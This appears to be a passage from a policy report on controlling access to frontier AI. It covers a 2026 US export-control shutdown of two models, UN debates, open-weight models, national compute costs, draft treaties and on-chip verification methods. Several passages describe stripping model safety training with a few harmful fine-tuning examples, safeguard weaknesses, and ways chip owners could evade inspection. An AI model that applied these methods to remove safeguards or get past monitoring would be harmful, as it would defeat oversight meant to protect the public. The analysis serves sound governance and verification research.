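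The government could reply that a model's answers reveal something of the model. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. But the essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from its runnable version, which is also possible but laborious. US regulations do not treat handing over the runnable version as this kind of export.

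Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's national security division, was more sympathetic. He thought some individual answers, such as those that help someone build an attack tool, might count as controlled technology. On that theory, a ban on all foreign use would be justified only if Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. Lutnick withdrew the requirement a week after Legion LegalTech sued, which made it less likely that a court would settle the question.

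### Speed, secrecy and unpublished criteria

The government's best argument is that it had to act quickly. Making a regulation usually requires publishing a draft and waiting for comments, and anyone in the world could have kept using the model in the meantime. Officials can send a letter to one company in an afternoon. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. By his account, the administration turned to export control reluctantly, as a last resort. A Commerce Department spokesman likewise pointed to the two weeks officials took to resolve the matter.

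The government's case is also supported by the fact that the warning came from Amazon, which had a financial reason to keep quiet because it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Officials also had some reason to doubt Anthropic's vetting. Semafor reported American concern that the company had given Mythos to a partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms provider.

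Anthropic disputes how serious the weakness was. It says several older and rival models, including some already available to the public, could reproduce everything in Amazon's report. It also says researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the old and the new model safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If both claims are right, the shutdown prevented very little. Anthropic has a great deal of money at stake, but others can easily test the first claim.

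Some secrecy was reasonable. A public description of an unrepaired weakness would have helped attackers. A published threshold might also tempt developers to train a model to score just below it, much as Nvidia designed the A800 to fall just outside the 2022 chip rule. But Anthropic says that officials gave it only verbal evidence and withheld the details, even though it was the one party that needed them to repair the weakness.

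The government could have kept a flaw secret and still published its rules. RUSI's central question is who sets the tiers, "on what published criteria, and with what recourse" for those excluded. Lutnick set the tiers and published no criteria, and a company outside the annex could only hope that he would change his mind. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control the "least answerable instrument" available to the administration, which had disclaimed mandatory licensing ten days earlier.

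Critics also suspected that officials were singling out Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June letter, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The limit on GPT-5.6 two weeks later weakens that charge, although officials threatened Anthropic with prosecution and only made a polite request of OpenAI.

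Allies received no separate treatment at any stage. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. None of them had broken a condition. A hosted model stops within the hour when the supplier withdraws it, whereas a reactor runs for months on the fuel already inside it. The nuclear cases also included a change of supplier, when France eventually replaced the United States at Tarapur. The think tank CEPA argued that the decision hurt cyber defenders, the group the schemes existed to serve.

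Restricting American models also achieves less as others catch up. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American assessment, published on 23 July, of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. In a separate set of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed-weight models averaged twenty such break-ins. The testers had switched off the American models' outer layer of safeguards, so the comparison is closer to what a trusted user gets than to what the public gets. In July 2026, limiting access to the least restricted American models therefore still denied attackers a real but shrinking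 advantage.

Both developers wanted rules that would outlast one Commerce Secretary. Two days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. After the shutdown, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating weaknesses in model safeguards. Each weakness would be scored on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily others could find it. With such a scale, both sides could have argued about specific ratings in June. The scale would not set the score at which a government may shut a model down, or give allies a way to keep their access. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish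 a temporary list entry with technical thresholds, which would at least let every developer see in advance whether a model needs a licence.

### The EU's powers to evaluate models

European law shows that a government can examine models under published rules. RUSI points to Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act, which allow the European Commission's AI Office to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself or through independent experts it appoints. The American order, by contrast, relies on a voluntary arrangement and a classified threshold.

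The EU AI Act's code of practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but does not define the term. RUSI finds that developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it also regulates them. European officials have powers to find out what a model can do, but those powers gave the EU no means of keeping Fable 5 available in June. ENISA's place in Glasswing depended on an invitation from the company.

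## How states without frontier developers have responded

After two American models went offline in June 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Most governments are in the same position because they host no company that trains leading models. They have claimed at the United Nations that access is a right, turned to open-weight models, and funded their own computing power.

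### Peaceful use at the General Assembly

In 2021 China submitted a resolution on peaceful uses to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. According to China Times, it was the first arms-control resolution that China had proposed and got passed at the UN in nearly 30 years. The Assembly adopted it that December and adopted new versions in 2022, 2024 and 2026.

The 2022 version of the UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* recognises an "inalienable right of all States" to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. The wording comes from Article IV of the NPT, which contains separate rights to nuclear energy and to take part in exchange, and calls only the first inalienable. The resolution calls the right to take part in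 exchange inalienable and extends it to every state and every peaceful technology. Its condition, that states should not abuse the right for proliferation, is looser than the treaty's.

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs claims that the nuclear, biological and chemical treaties already establish a right to the peaceful use of science and technology in general. Each treaty covers only its own field, not AI.

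Cuba, Russia, Syria and Pakistan were among the 26 states that co-sponsored the first draft. Syria's support was awkward because the other parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had suspended some of its rights earlier that year. Viet Nam also supported the draft, citing every state's right to technology for peaceful purposes. Switzerland voted against it, saying that two paragraphs wrongly challenged the legitimacy of export control regimes, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves 61 Texts*. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *United Nations General Assembly* raises the same objection to the 2024 draft, despite changes to the text.

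Their worry has some basis. The 2022 preamble says that control arrangements should be open to all states and not restrict access to technology that developing countries require for sustainable development. Taken literally, this would require the Nuclear Suppliers Group to admit Iran and would stop the group's members from refusing an enrichment plant to any developing country that said it needed one.

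Some states with an interest on both sides abstained. Brazil, which has its own enrichment plant and belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, abstained in 2021 because China had not incorporated other delegations' proposals to balance the text. India, now a member of the Australia Group, abstained in 2024 while acknowledging that developing countries gain much from scientific co-operation (Permanent Mission of India to the UN's *India's Explanations of Vote* (2024)).

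The Assembly adopted the first resolution by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions, and the 2024 version by 105 to 53, with 24 abstentions. The first vote took place on Christmas Eve, and 30 of the UN's 193 members did not vote at all, compared with 11 in 2024. Since the number of votes against did not change, the 27 additional votes in favour could all have come from states that had abstained or not voted the first time.

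China also weakened its case in the 2021 committee session by voting against a separate resolution that urged states to comply fully with their arms-control and non-proliferation obligations. The resolution passed by 166 votes to 3, with only North Korea and Iran joining China in opposition. China's delegate said he supported the basic elements of the text but complained about America's own record and its lobbying against the Chinese draft. The vote was a tactical protest, but it was a poor way to persuade suppliers that China wanted access to depend on compliance.

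The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI suggests that grievances about supply controls may have more to do with national export controls and Western sanctions than with the suppliers' groups. This fits AI well, because the main controls on AI chips are American regulations that no suppliers' group administers. When the Assembly adopted the fourth version in December 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun cited AI and the widening technology gap between rich and poor countries, and condemned a technological "iron curtain", according to Xinhua.

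The resolution gives little leverage to a state that has been refused AI chips. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind governments. The strongest request in the 2022 text is that states not maintain restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken", and the United States has not undertaken any obligation to supply AI chips.

### UN help with AI capacity

The Assembly agreed more easily on helping countries to use AI. In 2024 it adopted two resolutions without a vote, an American one in March on safe AI for development and a Chinese one in July on building AI capacity. Neither called on supplier states to give up any controls. The Assembly later created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where poorer states can learn and bargain, but neither has chips or computing time to distribute. The dialogue could matter most to the 118 countries,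 mainly in the developing world, that belonged to none of the major international AI governance initiatives in 2024.

In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) wants the dialogue to link access with limits on the most dangerous AI. He says many developing countries regard the NPT's promise of technology as under-delivered, and that an AI equivalent would have to be "real, funded, and early". His examples of existing access are national programmes, not UN ones. India runs a public computing programme, and two Swiss universities have published the Apertus model with its weights, data and training methods.

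Stauffacher argues that donated hardware achieves nothing without electricity, internet connections, engineers, public money, and training data in local languages, and lists shortages of all of them. About a third of the world's people are still offline.

### How far open-weight models lag

An open-weight model gives a government a copy that keeps working even if the supplier later decides to stop sharing it, which no UN resolution can do. How well the copy performs depends on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the most useful recent evidence, the British and American assessment of Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3.

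Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on 41 tasks, all of which used recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. With credit for partial progress, it scored 32%, up from 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. It trails the closed-weight models by a wide margin, though this result comes from a single benchmark of V8 flaws.

The gap was narrower in the simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, because Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 0.3% to 45%.

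In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that no public model could complete the centre's simulated attack on a company from start to finish. If the two exercises were similarly hard, an open-weight model could sometimes do in July what the best public models could not do four months earlier. Open-weight models therefore probably lag closed-weight ones by months rather than years on this task. The browser test can't be used to estimate the lag, because no open-weight model had yet matched the closed-weight models on it.

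### Access for everyone

Kimi K3 may be good enough for a state that wants to defend its hospitals and power grid. Sorting security alerts, reviewing code and deciding which repairs to make first do not require the best model. The state can also adapt the weights to its own language and keep sensitive data within its borders.

A state that uses open model weights still needs chips to run them. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on at least 64 accelerators. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3–5 billion, which implies roughly $2–3 million for 64 chips, including their share of the site's cost. Most governments can afford that, but a Singaporean research institute that can download the weights freely would now need an American licence to buy 64 H100s.

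Attackers get the same weights on the same terms. Kimi K3's model safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute had earlier found that a few dozen training examples could remove such safeguards within minutes. The need for hardware excludes some criminals, but others will rent chips from a cloud company, which may notice what they are doing. The American limit on remote access won't apply to them, because 64 H100s total about one million TPP and the limit is 12 million.

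In July 2026, technology companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and the French developer Mistral issued a joint statement defending open weights. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed-weight models creates single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. Anthropic and OpenAI did not sign, and that week they were arguing the opposite to officials in Washington. Both sides had commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to those who run open-weight models, while Anthropic and OpenAI lose customers to them.

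### Whether restriction makes AI less safe

Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access can move risk without reducing it. He says people cut off from good models keep using AI through smuggled chips, offshore providers and unmonitored copies, so the authorities see less than before. He accepts some controls but thinks restrictions need a supervised alternative, such as subsidised computing in monitored data centres.

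There is evidence that people evade restrictions on AI. American prosecutors dismantled a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer working under the chip controls, released an open-weight model in January 2025 that it claimed could rival the leading closed-weight ones. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity managers, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned.

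That falls well short of showing that restriction makes the world less safe, which would require comparing the harm done under restrictions with the harm that would have occurred without them. Smuggling also raises prices and causes delays, so controls that smugglers sometimes evade can still reduce the total supply. The survey concerns employees who broke company rules, often by using hosted tools whose developers can still monitor and block misuse. None of these cases involved a ban on publishing weights, the policy Gomes mainly argues against.

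He has a stronger technical argument. Researchers removed the safety training of both an open-weight model and OpenAI's closed-weight GPT-3.5 Turbo with as few as ten harmful examples. Retraining the OpenAI model through the company's own service cost them less than $0.20. Keeping weights private therefore does not prevent this tampering if the developer lets customers retrain the model. But a developer that finds the problem can screen the training examples, withdraw the service or close the account, none of which it can do with a copy on someone else's server.

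Gomes makes a good case against cutting off compliant users without offering them an alternative. He is less convincing when he argues that publication is safer, because that argument depends on future chips that could verify how people use a model, and the chips attackers already own would not do this.

His side has some historical support. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but the methods spread through academic papers and free software, and by 2000 it had largely dropped the controls. Woodward and Rogoyski accept the comparison but point out that a control can fail slowly. A state locked out of the best AI for two years would suffer real harm even if everyone eventually got it.

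### How secure the open-weight alternative is

A government can keep using weights it has stored on its own machines, but it may not get the next version. China, which produces several of the leading open-weight models, could stop its companies from publishing the weights of new ones, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. In July 2026, the United States was also reportedly considering restricting access to Chinese open-weight models. A group representing 179 founders and companies objected and asked officials to distinguish services that a foreign adversary operates from published weights that an American company runs itself.

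Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights, own enough chips to run them, and regularly practise switching over. They also want important services to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries. A week before the June shutdown, the US government similarly told its own national-security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep control of how their systems operate.

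### The cost of keeping up

Training a leading model at home is much more expensive. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the hardware and energy cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If that continues, a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

At the same time, older capabilities become cheaper. Better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level about every eight months, which makes each dollar go about 2.8 times as far after a year. Suppose a country matched the leaders once and then kept its budget constant. After a year, its effective computing power would have grown 2.8-fold and the leaders' by 3.5 × 2.8, or nearly tenfold:

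lag added per year = ln 3.5 ÷ ln (3.5 × 2.8) ≈ 0.55 years

The country would fall another six or seven months behind each year. This estimate assumes that everyone has the same methods and ignores improvements in chips, which help both sides. The leaders' spending may also grow more slowly as they run short of electricity and money. But the country would have to keep multiplying its budget to stay level, whereas a nuclear power station built in 1975 could still supply as much electricity 30 years later.

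Few countries are in a position to develop frontier AI themselves. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced AI, and they produced all 50 of the top-ranked foundation models. According to Epoch's figures, reproduced in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%. A 2024 study found that only 30 countries had public cloud data centres with AI chips.

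Woodward and Rogoyski, both at the University of Surrey, conclude that training at the leaders' pace is out of reach for states that start with little capacity. They consider the three cheapest goals in this table realistic for such states, and give the other two as costs of competing with the leaders:

| Goal | Approximate cost | What the state still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt an open-weight model to a national language | Under $10 million per model | New weights from abroad |
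| Test models and train specialists | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Access to the models |
| Run models for government and essential services | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Imported chips and someone else's weights |
| Build a cluster of 100,000 AI chips | $3–5 billion, plus 130–180 megawatts of power | Imported chips |
| Build a one-gigawatt AI data centre | Nearly $40 billion | Imported chips |

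Running models domestically would have protected a state against the June shutdown, but it does not protect against a halt in chip deliveries. Woodward and Rogoyski also think a government short of money would get more security from patching software and managing passwords than from training a model, because the known AI-run attacks exploited ordinary weaknesses.

### National programmes and their suppliers

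The largest national AI programmes have reduced some kinds of dependence more than others. The UAE has reportedly committed about $148 billion to AI since early 2024 and developed the Falcon family of open-weight models, but its chips are American, and it accepted limits on co-operation with China to get them. About 70% of the national projects in an index by the think tank CNAS have a foreign partner, usually an American one. CNAS concludes that a country that builds data centres to escape American cloud companies mostly ends up depending on another part of the American industry.

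Britain started with more resources than most of these states, including strong universities and a government institute that tests models. It has committed £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol draws about 5 megawatts, while a single leading training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. British companies are using Isambard-AI to build a national open-weight model, due in late 2026. The government does not claim in its official plans that Britain will match the leaders. British users lost access to Fable 5 in June along with everyone else.

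Smaller states can make data centres more affordable by sharing the cost. The European Union plans to invest in data centres under European-led consortia, and the UAE has financed a supercomputer in India that runs on American chips. Stauffacher recommends regional centres modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Members of such a centre would rely on one another, however, and the host may be drawn into a conflict. Stauffacher reports that attacks on Gulf data centres in June 2026 disrupted banking and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the fighting. Iran's experience with Eurodif, the French enrichment venture that never delivered it any uranium, suggests that members should agree in advance what happens if relations break down.

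### Galileo as a precedent

Allies have duplicated an American technology before, in satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Russia revived GLONASS, and China built BeiDou. Together the three systems cost tens of billions of dollars.

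Woodward and Rogoyski infer that when one state controls something that friendly states need, those states will pay for their own duplicates because they never fully believe its assurances. They think the problem is worse for AI because private companies own the models and answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to governments.

The Galileo precedent is a better guide to what allies will want than to what they can achieve. Galileo gives Europe much the same service as GPS, and that service does not become obsolete within a year. A European AI model that matched the best American one in 2027 would fall behind by 2028 unless Europe spent heavily again. Duplication makes more sense for data centres that run existing models, because an older but dependable system is still useful there.

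### Chinese chips

Other states could in principle avoid needing American licences by buying Chinese chips. In January 2025, the Biden administration saw no sign that Huawei had equipped any data centre outside China with its own advanced chips. Chinese production may have grown since then, but in 2026 Chinese companies were still renting Nvidia chips across Southeast Asia, and some bought H200s under American licences. This suggests that China still lacked enough comparable chips for its own industry, so a government that ordered from Huawei would compete with Chinese companies for supply.

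A state that buys from China may also lose its American supplies. G42 had to remove its Huawei equipment to get Nvidia's chips, and the Diffusion Rule set a similar condition for validated operators. Washington might refuse a licence because of a Chinese data centre even if the government kept it separate from its American ones. Chinese open-weight models have so far been easier to combine with American hardware. Kimi K3, for example, can run on Nvidia chips that a state already owns.

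## Designs for guaranteed access under safeguards

A government that stores a model's weights and owns the chips to run them can still lose access to the next model or the next shipment of chips. Several researchers have designed agreements under which a government would keep its access in return for accepting limits and inspections. No government has adopted any of these agreements.

### Chips in exchange for inspections

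*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, the closest copy of the nuclear bargain. Its members would not export the most advanced AI chips in large quantities to any country that did not comply with the rules of a new International AI Agency. A country that regulated its largest training runs, tracked its chips and passed the agency's checks could import these chips. Members could reassess a country that initially failed but later complied.

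The denial would apply only to chips that Belfield and his colleagues estimate make up less than 1% of high-end chips, so phones and ordinary computers would be unaffected. The plan guarantees compliant countries only permission to buy. Nobody would have to sell to them, and the plan sets no quantity or deadline. The agency would also have a duty to promote access and share benefits, much as the IAEA has, but the plan doesn't specify amounts for this either.

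Verification would start with a registry of chips. Belfield thinks this could work at first with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Auditors would visit a random sample of sites, and later chips would have built-in controls. The members could withdraw access by stopping exports. Belfield expects this to work because a company that cannot buy new chips soon falls behind. But the suppliers would then help judge whether their own customers had complied.

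He admits that the agreement could look like the NPT's division between haves and have-nots, and that Saudi Arabia and the UAE might resent it. He replies that US chip controls already exist and offer China no way out of them, whereas his agreement would. Yet he also thinks the agency would probably consist of US allies without China, which would make that way out hard to use. Singapore would be better off with a published test than with the licence requirement of November 2026. Poland needs no licence for ordinary purchases, so the test would only add conditions.

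### Two draft treaties against superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to stop AI development well before it produces systems that far exceed humans at every mental task. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards such systems as a threat to human survival. Their draft sets these limits:

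- It bans training runs above 10^24 operations.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring.
- It bans further training of an existing model above 10^23 operations.
- Any group of connected or co-located chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared, monitored facility.
- Members must stop research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or would help people evade the checks.

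The open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so nobody, not even the United States or China, could train a similar model by the same method. Existing models could stay in use. The limit of 16 chips is meant to make secret training too slow. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, though they would pass 10^22 in 18 days.

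Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would let members keep access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, which they present as a reason to join. Countries outside the agreement could not own large groups of AI chips. The United States and China would form the initial governing council, and each could veto decisions by the technical staff. Either could therefore refuse access to a small state that had satisfied the inspectors.

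*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence, sets almost the same limits but has a different governing structure. Its 15-member council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Most decisions would need a simple majority.

This draft also has the firmest rules on access. The treaty's agency would by default approve sales of AI chips between members and deny sales to non-members. If it did not answer a state's request for a medium-sized training run within 30 days, the state could go ahead. The agency could extend that deadline repeatedly, but the state could appeal against excessive delay. The council could vote by a two-thirds majority to exempt uses such as medical technology from the training limits.

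These are rights to a procedure, and Nvidia would still be free not to sell. The draft also requires members to switch off any hardware that the agency can't verify adequately, so a compliant state could lose the use of chips it already had, and a hospital could lose its service, because the inspection methods were poor.

Leaving the proposed treaty would be harder than leaving the NPT. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or permanently disable its large groups of chips before it left. After a violation, the council could order a member to give up hardware. As a last resort, the draft permits cyberattacks and military strikes on AI facilities, including those of countries that never joined. A government deciding whether to join would have to consider that threat along with the benefits.

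### Guarantees negotiated between governments

Woodward and Rogoyski start from the importing state's needs. They want that state to seek the kind of assurance governments already negotiate for energy and defence supplies: published criteria for restrictions, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies, and remedies if the supplier breaks the agreement. They also propose "fallback purchase rights". In June 2026, such terms could have given a European hospital notice before it lost access to its model, or at least a claim for a remedy afterwards.

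The proposal leaves verification and enforcement to the negotiators. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that importing states use what they control as leverage, such as Dutch chip-making machines or Taiwanese factories. That would help the Netherlands more than Kenya, though poorer states could bargain as a group. They also ask producer states to maintain access for cyber agencies and infrastructure operators in allied countries when restricting everyone else. An alliance is easier to identify than compliance, but favoring allies would exclude a neutral country that had followed every rule.

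Stauffacher proposes giving access to a wider group and asking less of its members. He bases his proposal on the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common rules for banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system and left other banks to national regulators. His binding rules would apply only to AI systems that were trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 operations and also showed abilities well beyond those of earlier systems. They would apply equally to American, Chinese and open-weight models.

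In the same negotiation, richer states would commit to helping others adapt open-weight models, share regional data centres and use publicly funded models. Stauffacher wants development banks to finance this through programmes whose results outsiders can measure. Most states would need no chip inspections, because they train no models using anywhere near 10^26 operations. But he doesn't specify how much computing power any state would receive or how a state would be suspended. As with Article IV of the NPT, much would depend on what donors later chose to fund.

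### How hardware could check a promise

An agency could begin with inspectors, purchase records and electricity meters. Most of the proposals that go further depend on five technical methods.

**Location checks** use the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key built into it and sends back. The server times the reply:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

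A chip that replies to a server within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 km away, because light travels 300 km in a millisecond and the signal has to travel both ways. If someone moved the chip from Warsaw to Shanghai, about 8,000 km, its reply to a server in Warsaw would take at least 53 milliseconds. Belfield puts the extra delay at a few microseconds, which is far too low. The owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner. To fake the chip's location, the owner would have to extract its key and put it in another device near the server.

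An inspector can use **signed reports** to learn what a chip has been running. A small security processor identifies the software as it loads, counts the operations and signs a summary. The summary includes a fresh random number from the inspector, so the owner can't resubmit an old one. The inspector adds up the reported operations and compares the total with what the state declared.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a more ambitious version. Their "guarantee processor" could prove what an AI chip had done and commit it to rules for its future use. An enclosure around the processor and the chip would disable the device if anyone tampered with it. Ansari notes that all data entering or leaving the chip would pass through the guarantee processor, and that nobody has published an estimate of how much this would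 slow the chip.

**Limits on linking chips** would hinder large-scale training, which depends on fast connections, but leave a small group of chips able to run a finished model. An agency could allow fast connections within each group and only slow ones between groups. Belfield suggests that suppliers could sell chips with such limits to countries they would not trust with ordinary chips. The limits would become less useful if researchers found better ways to train over slow connections, which is one reason both draft treaties restrict research on such methods.

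**Time-limited licences** allow each chip a set number of operations. The chip counts down as it works and slows or stops at zero. To continue, it needs a new certificate digitally signed by the licensor. Ansari describes one design that puts the licence check in 10,000 small blocks spread across the chip, so that disabling one would achieve little. Each block would use fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would add at most 0.5% to the 80 billion in an H100.

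**Sealed weights** let customers run a model on their own chips without letting them copy it. The developer sends the customer encrypted weights. The customer's chip produces a signed report proving that it is genuine and running approved software, and the developer then releases the decryption key to the chip's protected area. The customer sees only questions and answers. If the approved software includes the model's safeguards, the customer can't remove those either.

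| Method | What exists | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic recognition of AI training | Tested prototypes | Tests against customers who disguise their work |
| Location checks | The timing method and signed replies | Keys that a determined owner can't extract, on chips already in use |
| Signed reports | Security processors that identify software | A trustworthy count of AI operations |
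| Limits on linking | Fixed limits, as on Nvidia's A800 | Limits that an agency can adjust and verify |
| Time-limited licences | Designs | A working prototype on an AI chip |
| Sealed weights | Protected areas on commercial chips | Enclosures that can resist a government's laboratory |

The methods a treaty would need most are therefore the least ready. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for leading chip firms to develop on-chip controls, and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Had work begun when he published in April 2026, an agency could have started relying on these controls between late 2031 and early 2034. By then, the factories that make advanced chips may no longer be concentrated in so few countries. He argues that the hardware need not be unbreakable as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is also how nuclear seals work.

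### A hypothetical state that wants 5,000 chips

Suppose a country has accepted whatever AI rules exist and broken none. It wants computing power equal to that of 5,000 H100s, 4,000 for its hospitals and 1,000 to defend its networks. If it bought the chips, it would spend $150–250 million and need 6.5 to 9 megawatts of power, based on the figures Woodward and Rogoyski give for larger clusters.

| Arrangement | What the state gets | Dangerous uses that remain possible | Who can cut it off |
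|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The newest closed-weight models, on foreign servers | Attacks that look like security tests; requests that slip past the filters | The developer or its government, within hours |
| Monitored chips at home | Its own data centre, running any model the rules allow | Attacks using finished models; training small harmful models | The inspecting agency; also the supplier, if the chips need licences |
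| Locally held weights on unmonitored chips | A lasting copy that it can retrain | All of these, plus removing model safeguards, secret large-scale training and passing on copies | Nobody abroad, until the chips need replacing |

Hosted access would serve the cyber agency best under normal conditions, because in July 2026 the leading closed-weight models were still clearly better than open-weight models at finding exploitable software vulnerabilities. But the agency would have to reveal weaknesses in its own networks to a foreign company.

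If the monitored chips were in the country, patient records could stay there too. Kimi K3's developer recommends 64 chips per copy, so the hospitals' 4,000 chips could run 62 copies and the cyber agency's chips could run 15. Under the draft treaties, the whole site would have to be open to inspectors. At 40% of peak speed, all 5,000 chips together would reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 operations in about an hour and a half and the ban threshold of 10^24 in six days. Inspectors should notice if every hospital system stopped running for six days. But 500 chips diverted from ordinary work could do the same training in two months, and inspectors would have more trouble detecting that.

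Locally held weights would keep the hospitals running through a shutdown like the one in June. But the state and its neighbours would have to trust the state's officials not to misuse or leak the weights. Sealed weights would prevent most copying and retraining while the seal held, but they would protect the state against a cut-off only if the decryption keys did not expire.

### Civil and dangerous work on the same chips

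A nuclear inspector can tell reactor fuel from weapons-grade uranium by measuring it. But the same AI chips can be used to analyze X-rays or to look for flaws in a foreign power grid, and neither use changes the hardware. Critics conclude that no agency could guarantee the civil use without also permitting the dangerous one.

Supporters reply that the largest training runs do look different, because they keep thousands of linked chips busy for weeks. This is a good answer if the aim is to stop new and more powerful models. But a licence that only counts operations would not be enough. In thirty days of ordinary work at 40% of peak, each of the 5,000 chips would perform about 10^21 operations, for a total of 5 × 10^24. An allowance large enough for the hospitals would therefore be five times what a banned training run needs, so inspectors would also need signed reports or limits on linking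 chips.

Better methods would weaken even that answer. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take less than 4 × 10^22 in three years. They therefore want to restrict research as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that this would be hard to check because about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments that needed fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every group of chips that small. Testing whether an idea works at full scale takes far more computing power, which gives inspectors a better chance of detecting it.

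None of this stops someone from attacking a hospital with a finished model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, an agency would also have to control its use, with more invasive methods. Scher lists chips that run only approved models as one candidate. These chips would block a model built for attacks, but someone could still use the cyber agency's approved model to attack, and a hospital would need permission for each new diagnostic model. For cyber misuse, the strongest check is still the developer's ability to read requests, which only hosted access provides.

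### What inspectors would learn

Data centres hold medical records, company secrets and lists of unpatched security flaws. The annotated draft would let inspectors install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a state's declared work in the agency's own facility to check the declaration. For a medium-sized training run, the state would have to hand over all the training code and give staff supervised access to the data. Many governments would refuse. Belfield recalls that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets.

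Inspectors can limit what they learn about a facility's work by requesting less information. In one method that Belfield describes, they send a puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with undeclared training, but the inspectors never see what it is computing. On-site visits could be limited to checking a few racks for tampering. However, a busy chip might just as well be analyzing X-rays, and an agency would need more information to tell the difference.

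The monitoring device could also be used for spying. A government would wonder whether a foreign security processor installed in its cyber agency contained a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest publishing the device's design, or having rival states develop it together and justify every choice.

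If rivals can't co-operate that closely, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock unless both processors gave the same output. By Aarne and Petrie's illustrative figures, this duplication might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. The hypothetical state could then trust the device without trusting either bloc, as long as the blocs weren't colluding. The design protects better against secret manipulation than against failure, because either processor could lock the device.

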